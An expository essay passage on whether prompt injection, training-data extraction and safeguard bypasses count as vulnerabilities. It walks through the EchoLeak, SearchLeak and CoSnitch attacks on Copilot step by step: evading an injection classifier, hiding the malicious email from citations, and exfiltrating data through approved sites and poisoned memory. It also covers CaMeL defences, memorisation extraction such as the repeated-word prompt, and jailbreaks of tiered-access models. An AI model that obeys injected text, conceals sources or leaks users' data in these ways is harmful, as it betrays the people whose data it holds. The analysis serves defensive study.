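Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot for organizations, answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, documents and chats that the employee can open. It copies what it finds into the model's context, the text the model uses to write an answer. Only people inside the organization can use it, but anyone outside can email an employee, and Copilot may copy that email into the context.

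Researchers at Aim Security used this to build EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Their head of research describes the attack in detail in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), as does a later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

1. **Get past the mail check.** The attacker sends the employee an email with instructions in it. Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to recognize prompt injections, to stop such messages. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were for the human reader and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
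2. **Get into an answer.** The email does nothing until the employee asks Copilot a question and the search brings it up. The researchers wrote a long message with sections on many common office subjects, so that some part of it would match many different questions. Copilot then placed the stranger's text in the same context as the company's own documents.
3. **Choose the data.** The email asked for the most sensitive item in the context. The attacker didn't need to know what was there, since the model made the choice.
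4. **Send it out.** Copilot couldn't send email, but its answers could contain images, and a browser loads an image from whatever web address the answer gives. The stolen text was part of that address. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. Microsoft also had a list of approved sites from which the browser could load images. One approved address belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any other page on request, so a Microsoft server passed the data on to the attacker.

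The email also told its reader never to mention it, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Ravia lists four safeguards that the attack bypassed: the classifier, the link filter, the list of approved sites and the citation of sources.

The exposed data belonged to the employee and the employer. It could include the chat history, any document that Copilot had retrieved, and names that Microsoft loads into every conversation. Anyone with an email account could be the recipient. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that reaches protected data through a privileged one. The network tool ping, which Seaborn and Dullien targeted, is a privileged program of this kind.

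"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to click on anything, but he did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email, and the attacker could get only what was in the context at that moment. Most of the published detail about EchoLeak comes from Aim, which sells protection against such attacks, but the evidence that the exploit worked is strong. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no use of the attack against customers.

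EchoLeak had a vendor, a product, a patch and a clear impact, whereas CERT/CC had to leave most of its form blank when it recorded a flaw in a whole class of models. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's description of an "unauthorized attacker" who can "disclose information over a network". Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US government's database gave it 7.5. Both scored it as a security flaw rather than a problem with answer quality.

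Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first case of its kind in a real product, which is true only if the definition requires that the victim doesn't have to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak that researchers found in the same product in February 2024, in which the victim had to click a link that carried the stolen data. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented that he had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. He says the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

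### Two more Copilot leaks in 2026

Varonis, the security firm that found Reprompt, published two more attacks on Copilot in 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) (CVE-2026-42824) begins with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains a request written by the attacker. When an employee clicks the link, Copilot's search page runs the request as if the employee had typed it. Copilot searches the mailbox with the employee's permissions and puts what it finds into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only on the finished answer, and the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address.

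Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak sent data out through an approved site, in this case Bing, which was already on the approved list that Ravia published in his account of EchoLeak a year earlier. Varonis points out that the timing error and the routing through Bing are long-known types of web flaw, and that an attacker could not have used them here without the injected request. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft marked the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5. Microsoft's guide for AI products reserves its top rating for attacks that require no action from the victim, and this one required a click, so the label is higher than the guide would suggest.

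Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes attacks on the consumer version, Copilot Personal (CVE-2026-24301). The first also starts with a link that runs a request as the user. Copilot could read connected services from other companies, such as Gmail and Google Drive, and could fetch web pages itself, so the attacker needed no trick with images. Varonis also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden text on the page could write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory. Those instructions would affect every later conversation, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted them. In one demonstration, the researchers made Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless.

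The researchers used Copilot's own answers to work out how to build the CoSnitch link. They kept asking it why a link could not run a request automatically, and one of its explanations revealed an undocumented setting that worked. An over-detailed answer about how a product works doesn't cross a trust boundary on its own, but this one was useful to someone looking for a way across, much as a list of weak memory cells would be. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives the severity as 8.8. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the attack.

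The model was not solely to blame for either attack. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from other people's text would have followed the request in each link, because the application presented a stranger's words as the user's own.

### Where the flaw lies

Joseph Thacker, who earns bounties by finding flaws in products, would draw a broader lesson from that. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that in around 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection. On this view the injection is only the means of delivery. He imagines a program that lets people chat with their email, and describes three ways to steal a summary of someone's messages:

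| How the summary gets out | Thacker's repair |
|---|---|
| The program loads an image from the attacker's site | Ask the user before loading outside content, or load images only from trusted sites |
| The model emails the summary to the attacker | Make the user approve outgoing messages |
| The model requests a web page at the attacker's address | Forbid such requests, ask first, or allow only addresses that the user supplied |

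The injected text could be almost the same each time, but the developer has to change a different part of the program. Thacker also complains that some companies see "prompt injection" in several reports and close all but one as duplicates, which costs researchers money and leaves flaws unfixed.

Thacker's 95% is an estimate from experience, and he gives no count to support it. EchoLeak supports much of his case, since the data would have stayed inside the company if the browser had not loaded the image. But it also shows how hard it is to stop data from leaving. One of Thacker's fixes is to allow images only from a short list of trusted sites. Microsoft had such a list, and EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through sites on it.

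The security blogger chasepd makes a similar argument and adds a useful test of whether the model matters, which is to ask if the attacker could have done the same thing without it. In one of his examples, a car dealer's agent agrees to sell a car for a dollar. The dealer's ordering system accepts any price it receives, so a customer could have sent it that price directly. The fault is therefore in the ordering system, not the model. The test works well when the attacker is the user. When the attacker is a stranger and the model holds somebody else's authority, the test shows that the model is essential to the attack. The landlord, for example, can get a bank statement from the tenant's files only through the assistant. chasepd accepts that prompt injection matters when an agent has wide powers and acts out of its user's sight.

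In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Daniel Miessler (2025) disagrees with Thacker and argues that it is. He compares the model to the Pope, whose work requires him to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers is still a weakness in the Pope's security, and people who call it one may think of other ways to do the work. Miessler would like people to keep looking for new model designs in the same way. His better argument is about SQL injection. The damage from SQL injection also depends on what the database contains and what the application may do with it, but people still call the mixing of commands and data the vulnerability.

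Thacker and Miessler agree on most of the facts. Thacker doesn't think developers can reliably remove prompt injection by giving the model better instructions. Miessler grants that ordinary language has no equivalent of the fix databases have for SQL injection, and that anyone who reports a prompt injection to a bounty programme should show what it can do. They disagree about whether a flaw that nobody can currently repair should be called a "vulnerability". The answer affects who feels responsible for it. If the flaw belongs only to applications, each developer has to block the ways an attack could do harm through their own application, and model makers bear little responsibility.

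Rowhammer raises the same question. The defect was in the memory chips, but the harm depended on the operating system, which put page tables next to memory that an attacker could hammer. In 2015 someone could have said, with some justification, that this placement was the real vulnerability. That would have been useful for defence, but the chips would still have been defective, and other groups went on to attack other targets through them. By that precedent, Miessler is right about the name. The Copilot leaks also support him, because the same weakness was behind leaks through several different routes.

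One difference from the hardware case supports Thacker's view. The kernel's programmers could reasonably expect memory to keep what they stored in it, but nobody has promised application developers that a model will ignore instructions in an email, and the NCSC tells them to assume that it won't. A company that gives a model both a stranger's text and a way to send data out is therefore building on a part with a known defect, and shares the blame for any attack that results.

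Thacker accepts an exception, where prompt injection is probably a vulnerability in its own right: a model that reads a company's security logs and raises an alert when it detects an attack. Logs record what outsiders do, so an intruder may be able to get his own text into them, and that text might cause the model to ignore the break-in. The intruder gains from the missing alert, without needing the model to use a tool or send data anywhere. Thacker sees no control in the surrounding software that could prevent this. A person could check everything, but that would defeat the purpose of the system.

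Proofpoint's spam filter is in this situation, because the model's verdict was itself the check at the trust boundary. So is David C's recruiter, since the candidate only wants a good score. These cases make the remaining 5% seem more important. Thacker's figure probably reflects the assistants and agents that bounty hunters like him examine, and it would fall if companies gave models more decisions to make on their own.

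### Putting the boundary outside the model

If the model can't keep two people's text apart, the software around it can limit what the model is able to do as a result. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Once the tenant's assistant has opened the landlord's email, it may do only what the landlord could do, so it has no access to the tenant's files.

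The rule is easy to state and check, but it makes the assistant much less useful. The assistant could still summarize the email, but it could not compare the landlord's claims with the lease. The rule also has to cover more than tools in the usual sense. In EchoLeak, the private documents were already in the context beside the email, and the browser sent the data out. To follow the rule, Copilot would have had to avoid using outside mail and internal documents in the same answer, or prevent the answer from loading anything from outside.

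CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of the usefulness. It uses two models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Suppose the tenant asks the system to add the boiler inspection date from the landlord's latest email to his calendar.

1. **Plan.** A privileged model sees the tenant's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the date out of it and creates a calendar entry.
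2. **Read.** A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. The landlord's hidden line may fool it completely, but the program has no step that attaches a bank statement, and the quarantined model can't add one. The worst it can do is return the wrong date.
3. **Check.** The interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before every use of a tool, it consults rules that the operator has set, for example that nothing from a private file may go to someone without the right to read it.

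If the plan contains a choice, the landlord's email can influence which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't add a new step. The rules in the third step deal with attempts to change the details of a planned step. If the tenant had asked the assistant to send a document to an address in the email, the plan would already include sending, and the landlord could try to change what went out or where. Like Hardy's capabilities, CaMeL ties permission to the particular item instead of granting it to the program as a whole.

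Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much security the separation provides without any rules in force. They used AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and some of the text they read contains planted instructions. They adapted it so that one agent passes parts of each task to others. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. When the researchers made the agents pass such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

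On a second benchmark, of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that the restrictions hinder better models less. The separate channel between agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

Enforcing the rules reduces task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that it completed about half as many with the rules on. In an adapted run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the rival system the paper introduces. Researchers who present a competitor have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so 29 may be low. In a small test in *The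 Devil is in the Context* (2026), with 40 attack cases and an older model, GPT-4o mini, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 70% to 32.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

Part of the loss arises because the privileged model has to write a program that handles the contents of an email before anyone has opened it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what every tool returns before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Better documentation doesn't help with tasks in which the next step depends on what the text says. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey covering 41 pieces of work, found that most defences can't support such tasks. If the tenant tells his assistant to go through the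 inbox and do whatever his manager asks, he wants the manager's email to count as an instruction. Software can treat it as one only if somebody first specifies whose requests count and for what.

CaMeL's tracking of secret data also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag stays "yes" and CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, although anyone who sees it now knows that the balance is high. They built an alternative with a mathematical proof that covers such cases, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. Attacks that falsify data without giving any instruction are even harder to stop. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of them succeeded against CaMeL with its rules on, compared with 49.1% without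 CaMeL.

CaMeL also trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. The links in SearchLeak and CoSnitch would have sent the attacker's words to the privileged model, and only the rules on where data may go could then have stopped the theft. CaMeL would not protect Thacker's log reader. The quarantined model would read the doctored log and report that nothing was wrong, the program would run as planned, and no alert would go out.

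## Is there anything privileged inside the model itself?

The bank statement the landlord wanted was never part of the model. The chatbot got access to it when the tenant connected his files. If the tenant disconnects them, the landlord can still make the chatbot say odd things, but it will have no files to send him.

The sceptic's second objection starts from this bare model. Seaborn and Dullien targeted a page table because a program that can write to one controls the machine. Attackers also often target signing keys, the secret numbers that software companies use to mark updates as genuine, because a thief who copies one can pass off malware as an update. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no list of permissions and no master key, so a quirk seems to give an attacker nothing privileged to reach.

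The model's weights are valuable, since anyone who copied them would have the developer's product. But getting an odd answer from the model doesn't give anyone the weights. To meet the objection, the answers themselves must provide something worth having. This could be text the model memorized from its training data, or an ability the developer reserves for certain customers.

### How researchers define and measure memorization

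A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, so it could earn a perfect score by memorizing all of it. In practice, models memorize a small part word for word, and much of what they memorize is harmless. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, could recite the MIT License, which software projects copy so often that it appeared thousands of times in the training data.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) offers a definition meant to separate such cases from troubling ones. A string *s* is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some opening text. The model has "*k*-eidetically" memorized *s* if *s* is extractable and occurs in at most *k* training documents. The licence meets this definition only if *k* is in the thousands, whereas a private person's phone number may meet it with *k* = 1.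 The smaller the *k*, the more likely it is that nobody meant the model to learn the string.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) classifies memorized text by what a tester needs to retrieve it. Text is discoverable if the model completes it when given the words that precede it in the training data. It is extractable if someone without the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it. Extractable text matters more to an attacker, because someone who already has the first half of a private letter has usually seen the rest.

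A match also has to be long enough to rule out chance. Nasr and colleagues required 50 consecutive tokens, about 37 words. They compared news articles with an older training collection and found that, apart from quotations, no overlap ran longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that length to get the 50-token threshold.

One attempt gives only a yes or a no, although a model may produce a passage on some attempts and not on others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability that a model will produce a 50-token passage exactly, given the 50 tokens before it:

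*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the right next token. Even if every factor is 90%, the product is only about 0.5%. They count a passage as memorized if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires the factors to average about 87%. The words of ordinary prose are too hard to predict for a model to come near that average unless it has stored the passage. They treat extraction as evidence of memorization, but they don't assume that all memorized text can be extracted, since a model can hold text that nobody has a practical way of getting out.

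### 604 passages from GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 because OpenAI had trained it on public web pages, so anything they extracted would already be public. Their attacker could send text to the model and get back the probability it assigned to that text, but could not see the weights.

1. **Generate.** They had the model write 600,000 samples, a third of them from each of three ways of starting.
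2. **Rank.** They scored the samples with six measures of how likely each was to be a recitation. The most successful one compared how predictable the model found a text with how far an ordinary file compressor could shrink it. A phrase repeated over and over is easy for both, and a random serial number should be hard for both. If the compressor struggles with a text that the model predicts easily, the model has probably seen it before.
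3. **Check.** They picked 1,800 candidates, searched for each with Google, and asked OpenAI to look for them in the training data.

The researchers confirmed 604 of the 1,800 candidates, and the best combination of methods had a confirmation rate of two thirds. Most of the confirmed samples were news stories, log files, licences and similar text. But 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals, and one was an identifier of random characters that had appeared in a single training document. The worst case gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The true total was probably much higher, since the researchers inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples.

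Larger models also memorized more. In one test, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every web link that appeared at least 33 times in a certain document, while the smallest reproduced none of them.

### The repeated word

By 2023 developers were giving chatbots further training to make them helpful in conversation, and this seemed to have fixed the problem. When Nasr and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with random scraps of text, only 0.02% of its output belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with about 0.85% for a closely related model with less conversational training.

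They then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then drifted into other text, much of it nonsense but some of it training data. To identify the training data, the researchers merged four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for every 50-token stretch of output. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. Under this prompt, ChatGPT emitted training data at about 150 times its normal rate.

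The team checked 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, addresses, birthdays and similar personal details, and 16.9% of those outputs contained details that also appeared in the store. The count of passages is an underestimate. When the researchers looked up 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 on the web, only 70 of which had matches in the store.

Nobody has fully explained the drift. It happened only with words that the model treats as a single token. The researchers suspect that a long run of one token resembles the marker that separates documents in the training data, after which a model learns to ignore what came before and start afresh. Their supporting measurements come from a different model, LLaMA 7B, so this explanation is a guess for ChatGPT.

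Of all the known quirks of language models, this one probably comes closest to a reliability fault that became an exploit. A chatbot that starts writing gibberish after repeating "poem" four hundred times seems to have a trivial defect. Several other researchers came across it in early August 2023, about a month after Nasr and colleagues, and didn't realize that they were looking at training data. Nasr and colleagues admit that they didn't at first either. The quirk became an extraction attack, with no change to the trigger, when someone compared the gibberish with nine terabytes of web pages.

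The usual test would have missed most of this memorized text. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had recited and prompted it with each passage up to its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly. An auditor relying on that test would have concluded that the model held little recoverable text. Similarly, a memory chip can pass its factory tests and still flip bits under a pattern that nobody tried.

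The team reported the flaw to OpenAI at the end of August, worked with the company on a remedy, and published after 90 days. The repeated-word prompt did not extract data from any other commercial model they tried, so the flaw is narrower than Rowhammer. A provider can also change a hosted model for everyone at once, which no chip maker can do with memory it has already sold.

The comparison is weakest in what the attacker gained. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the attack did cross a line between the company and its customers. But it cost $200, which is a lot for text as freely available as a website's terms of service. The result also reflects how the researchers checked it. They counted a passage only if it appeared in public data, and they confirmed the personal details the same way, so they could not have recognized a private letter if ChatGPT had recited one.

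Later research suggests that the cause is more general than one prompt. *Retracing the Past* (2025) attributes the output of training text to the model's uncertainty and describes a method meant to induce it. For chatbots with conversational training, the method also involves retraining the model on mismatched questions and answers. An outsider can do that only if the developer sells fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples.

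### Whole books

Until 2025, most published extractions were a few words or paragraphs long. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models to see how much of 200 books each had memorized. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

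A person who downloads a model can control how it generates text, and its developer's filters are no longer in the way. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial services in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece of a book's opening and asked for the rest in instalments. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got round their safeguards. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

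| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of requesting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they used different settings for each. They also picked books that Llama was known to have memorized, and even so, most of their runs on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and every model failed to continue even its opening. They told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which the procedure still worked on some of the services.

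The lasting flaw is the text stored in the model, and the repeated word was one way of reaching it. In 2025, two commercial services reproduced most of a novel when asked to continue it, so extraction no longer looked like a freak event that one odd prompt had caused and one remedy had ended, as it could in 2023.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a further, less secure claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

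Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the percentages. The percentage counts every word of a book that falls within a match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The usual minimum is 37 words. The summaries also supply names, events and their order, so a capable model can produce the author's phrasing without having stored it. In Cooper's invented example, the summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", an eight-word match. Cooper would have liked to see the same procedure run on books too new for the models to have seen.

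Cooper co-wrote the other two book studies, which use rival measures, but much of his argument can be checked against the released code. A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* now gives the lengths of the matches, which mostly support him. In the tests across different authors, 76.6% of the counted words were in matches of five to nine words and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. The revision also compares the books with unrelated text to estimate chance matches, though that doesn't seem to settle whether the summaries leaked the wording. But GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of one book, Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, in stretches of 50 words or more, which no summary could explain.

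Cooper puts the cost of the GPT-4o experiments alone at $11,500 or more, which is over $140 a book for scattered pieces of books that shops sell whole. A memorized novel is therefore worth little to a reader, but it may be worth a great deal to an author who is suing the developer, because it is evidence of copying. Cooper says he wrote his critique partly because would-be plaintiffs had been asking him about the paper.

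### "It was already public"

Training data comes from several kinds of source, and extracting it from a model matters less when the source is a public web page, which anyone can read without a chatbot. Carlini and colleagues grant that their own attacks were "not particularly severe" for this reason.

Text from ordinary public pages is not privileged. Nobody is harmed when a model recites a website's terms of service, and the attacker gets past only the developer's secrecy about its training data. The exception is a page whose owner has taken it down. GPT-2 could recite some text that had since disappeared from the pages it came from. Deleting a page restricts access to its text, and extracting that text from the model gets around the restriction.

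Books are public only in that anyone can buy one. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, for the passages they had extracted. About 61% were in neither, although 80 of the 81 books were in known collections of pirated books. An exact search misses copies with small differences, so 61% is probably too high. Still, a good part of the text seems to have come from whole books rather than quotations on the web. Extracting it bypasses the price of the book, and authors and publishers lose by it.

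Personal details are harder to classify. The person whose address GPT-2 recited had posted it online as a contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues explain the harm in terms of contextual integrity, the idea that information should be used in keeping with the expectations of the setting where someone shared it. An address that is fine on a project page may not be fine in an answer to a stranger's question about something else. Models also mix details up. In one sample, GPT-2 attributed a real murder to a man who had died in an unrelated mass shooting. These outputs harm real people, but the attacker didn't have to get past an access check to obtain the data, so they are better described as privacy breaches than as exploits.

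Leaked credentials, such as a password or access key that somebody posted by mistake, come closest to the signing key. They are valuable because they give access to something behind a boundary, and the victim is the account's owner. Carlini and colleagues name passwords among the things an extraction attack could expose, and Pastebin, a site they describe as known to host sensitive material, was among the most common sources of GPT-2's training text. But their list of what GPT-2 recited has no category for credentials. The closest things they found were random identifiers. The closest thing Nasr and colleagues found was a bitcoin address, which lets people send money to an account but not take it out.

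An attacker may also recover a password without any hint of which account it opens, because these attacks bring out whatever the model happens to recite. An owner who learns of the leak can change the password, which makes the stored copy useless, but can't do the same for a home address.

The sceptic's reply fails completely for private fine-tuning data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails and then lets the public use it. The emails were never public, and the company had promised to keep them from strangers. A stranger who extracts one has crossed a boundary in the full sense, and both the customers and the company are victims. Carlini and colleagues mentioned Gmail's autocomplete feature as an example of this kind of training, since its model learned from users' private messages, reportedly with protective measures in place.

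The evidence here is thinner because researchers must already know the private data to confirm that they have extracted it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) got around this by testing models whose makers publish the data from the later stages of training. Many of the outputs were exact or near copies of real training examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines an attacker who slips his own examples into data that someone else will use for fine-tuning, then queries the finished model. On a finance question-and-answer dataset, the Qwen models leaked the most by most measures after ordinary fine-tuning, with no planted examples. The paper's explanation is that the questions were generic, so the models may have seen similar ones earlier in training or guessed them.

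None of the results on web text establish how much private data would leak. Nasr and colleagues found that two OpenAI models with different fine-tuning had memorized the same passages, and inferred that the passages came from the original web training. Their attack therefore provides little evidence about data OpenAI added later. A company that wants to know whether its customers' emails can be extracted has to test its own model, which few others can do.

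### One model, two kinds of customer

The other possible target appeared in 2026, when developers began to sell one model under different restrictions to different people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, announced two products with "the same underlying model". Fable 5 was for general use. When classifiers detected a request on certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of people who defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests.

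According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the classifiers responded to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Use of an earlier version supported the company's concern about cybersecurity. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 organizations had been trying that version since April and had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. An attacker could look for the same kinds of flaws in other people's systems.

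Anthropic kept the arrangement when it replaced both products on 1 September. According to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organizations it has vetted. BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* describes these users as scientists and security researchers. OpenAI set a similar limit that week for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

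Under this policy, two people can send the same request to the same weights, and only one gets the full answer, because of who they are. An operating system does much the same when it lets an administrator open a file and turns another user away. When a chatbot declines to write an obscene limerick, it declines for everybody, so a user who gets the limerick anyway has gained nothing reserved for more trusted people. But when Fable declines a request that Mythos would fulfil, some people have permission to get the answer, and anyone else who gets it has gained something they are not authorized to have. Anthropic has also begun to describe jailbreaks, which are ways past the safeguards, by severity, as a software company does with its flaws. Its September report, for example, mentions finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak.

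The boundary consists of classifiers, which are themselves models. It resembles Proofpoint's spam filter more than a page table, because it decides by probability and sometimes misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. Its caution therefore inconveniences harmless users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi calls the range of biology questions that trigger it "sometimes comically" broad. He still defends the design, because the public would otherwise have had the weaker Opus for every request, not Mythos.

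An attacker who gains control of a page table can take over the whole machine, whereas someone who gets one blocked answer out of Fable has only that answer, and the developer may notice and close the gap. The damage also falls on outsiders, such as the owners of software the answer helps to attack, while the developer and its other customers may lose nothing. A more ambitious attacker, such as a competitor, can try to copy the restricted ability by collecting a great many answers and training a model on them, a practice called distillation. iTnews reports that Fable 5 has a separate classifier to detect distillation, so Anthropic treats the ability as property as well as a hazard.

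### Knowledge that the user could find elsewhere

The sceptic can make the same reply here as for web pages. Libraries hold chemistry textbooks, and websites explain how common software flaws work. If a model refuses to state a fact that is in every textbook, a user who extracts it has only saved the time of looking it up. A library book isn't a privileged target, and a fact printed in it doesn't become one because a chatbot has been told to withhold it.

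The reply is weaker when the concern is the model's abilities, because the useful answer often doesn't exist until the model works it out. A search engine can find an explanation of memory errors, but it can't search a hospital's software for one that nobody has reported. Similarly, books on lock-picking are easy to buy, but a locksmith who will open any door for any caller should still ask customers to prove they live there.

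Comparing the restricted model with publicly available ones gives a rough measure of the difference. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting flaws, iTnews reports that Mythos 5 scored 10.75 on the part that covers Chrome's JavaScript engine. Two publicly available models, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 5.56 and 4.44. The figures are Anthropic's own, and a company that sells exclusive access has reasons to make the gap look large. But this is the right comparison, because the classifiers protect only the ability that the restricted model adds to the best publicly available alternative.

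Biology and chemistry make a harder case. Anthropic judges that its September model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Known weapons have been made before, so much of the relevant knowledge must exist outside the model. Anthropic still restricts that knowledge because of the help the model can give, which can include choosing the right facts, putting them in order and explaining what went wrong. Whether that help is large compared with a determined search of the literature is an empirical question, and Anthropic's own judgment only begins to answer it.

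An ability can also stop being privileged without anyone getting past the safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic presents as a loosening from Fable 5. Rivals can have the same effect by releasing an equally capable model. A way past the safeguards might therefore have been very valuable in June, though by September part of what it unlocked was available to any paying customer.

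## Must a fault repeat on demand to be exploited?

The sceptic's third objection is that a quirk with no dependable trigger can't be exploited, because an exploit is a procedure and nobody can build a procedure on such a quirk. A memory cell that Rowhammer has flipped once will probably flip again, but a chatbot's odd answer may never recur. Someone who coaxes a restricted answer out of Fable one day may type the same words the next day and get a refusal.

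Attackers don't always need to repeat a fault at will to exploit it. Some hardware attacks did depend on that, but in at least one famous case a single fault was enough, and the attacker didn't need to know when it would happen or exactly what would go wrong.

### Mapping the weak cells

Nobody can predict exactly when a Rowhammer flip will occur, but Kim and colleagues found over ten rounds of testing that the same cells tend to fail again. An attacker can therefore hammer his own memory, record which cells fail, and plan an attack that uses them.

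Seaborn and Dullien's kernel exploit made only partial use of repeatability. Once it had found a weak cell, it relied on luck, and a flip in the wrong place could crash the machine. In 2016 two overlapping groups of researchers removed most of this reliance on luck.

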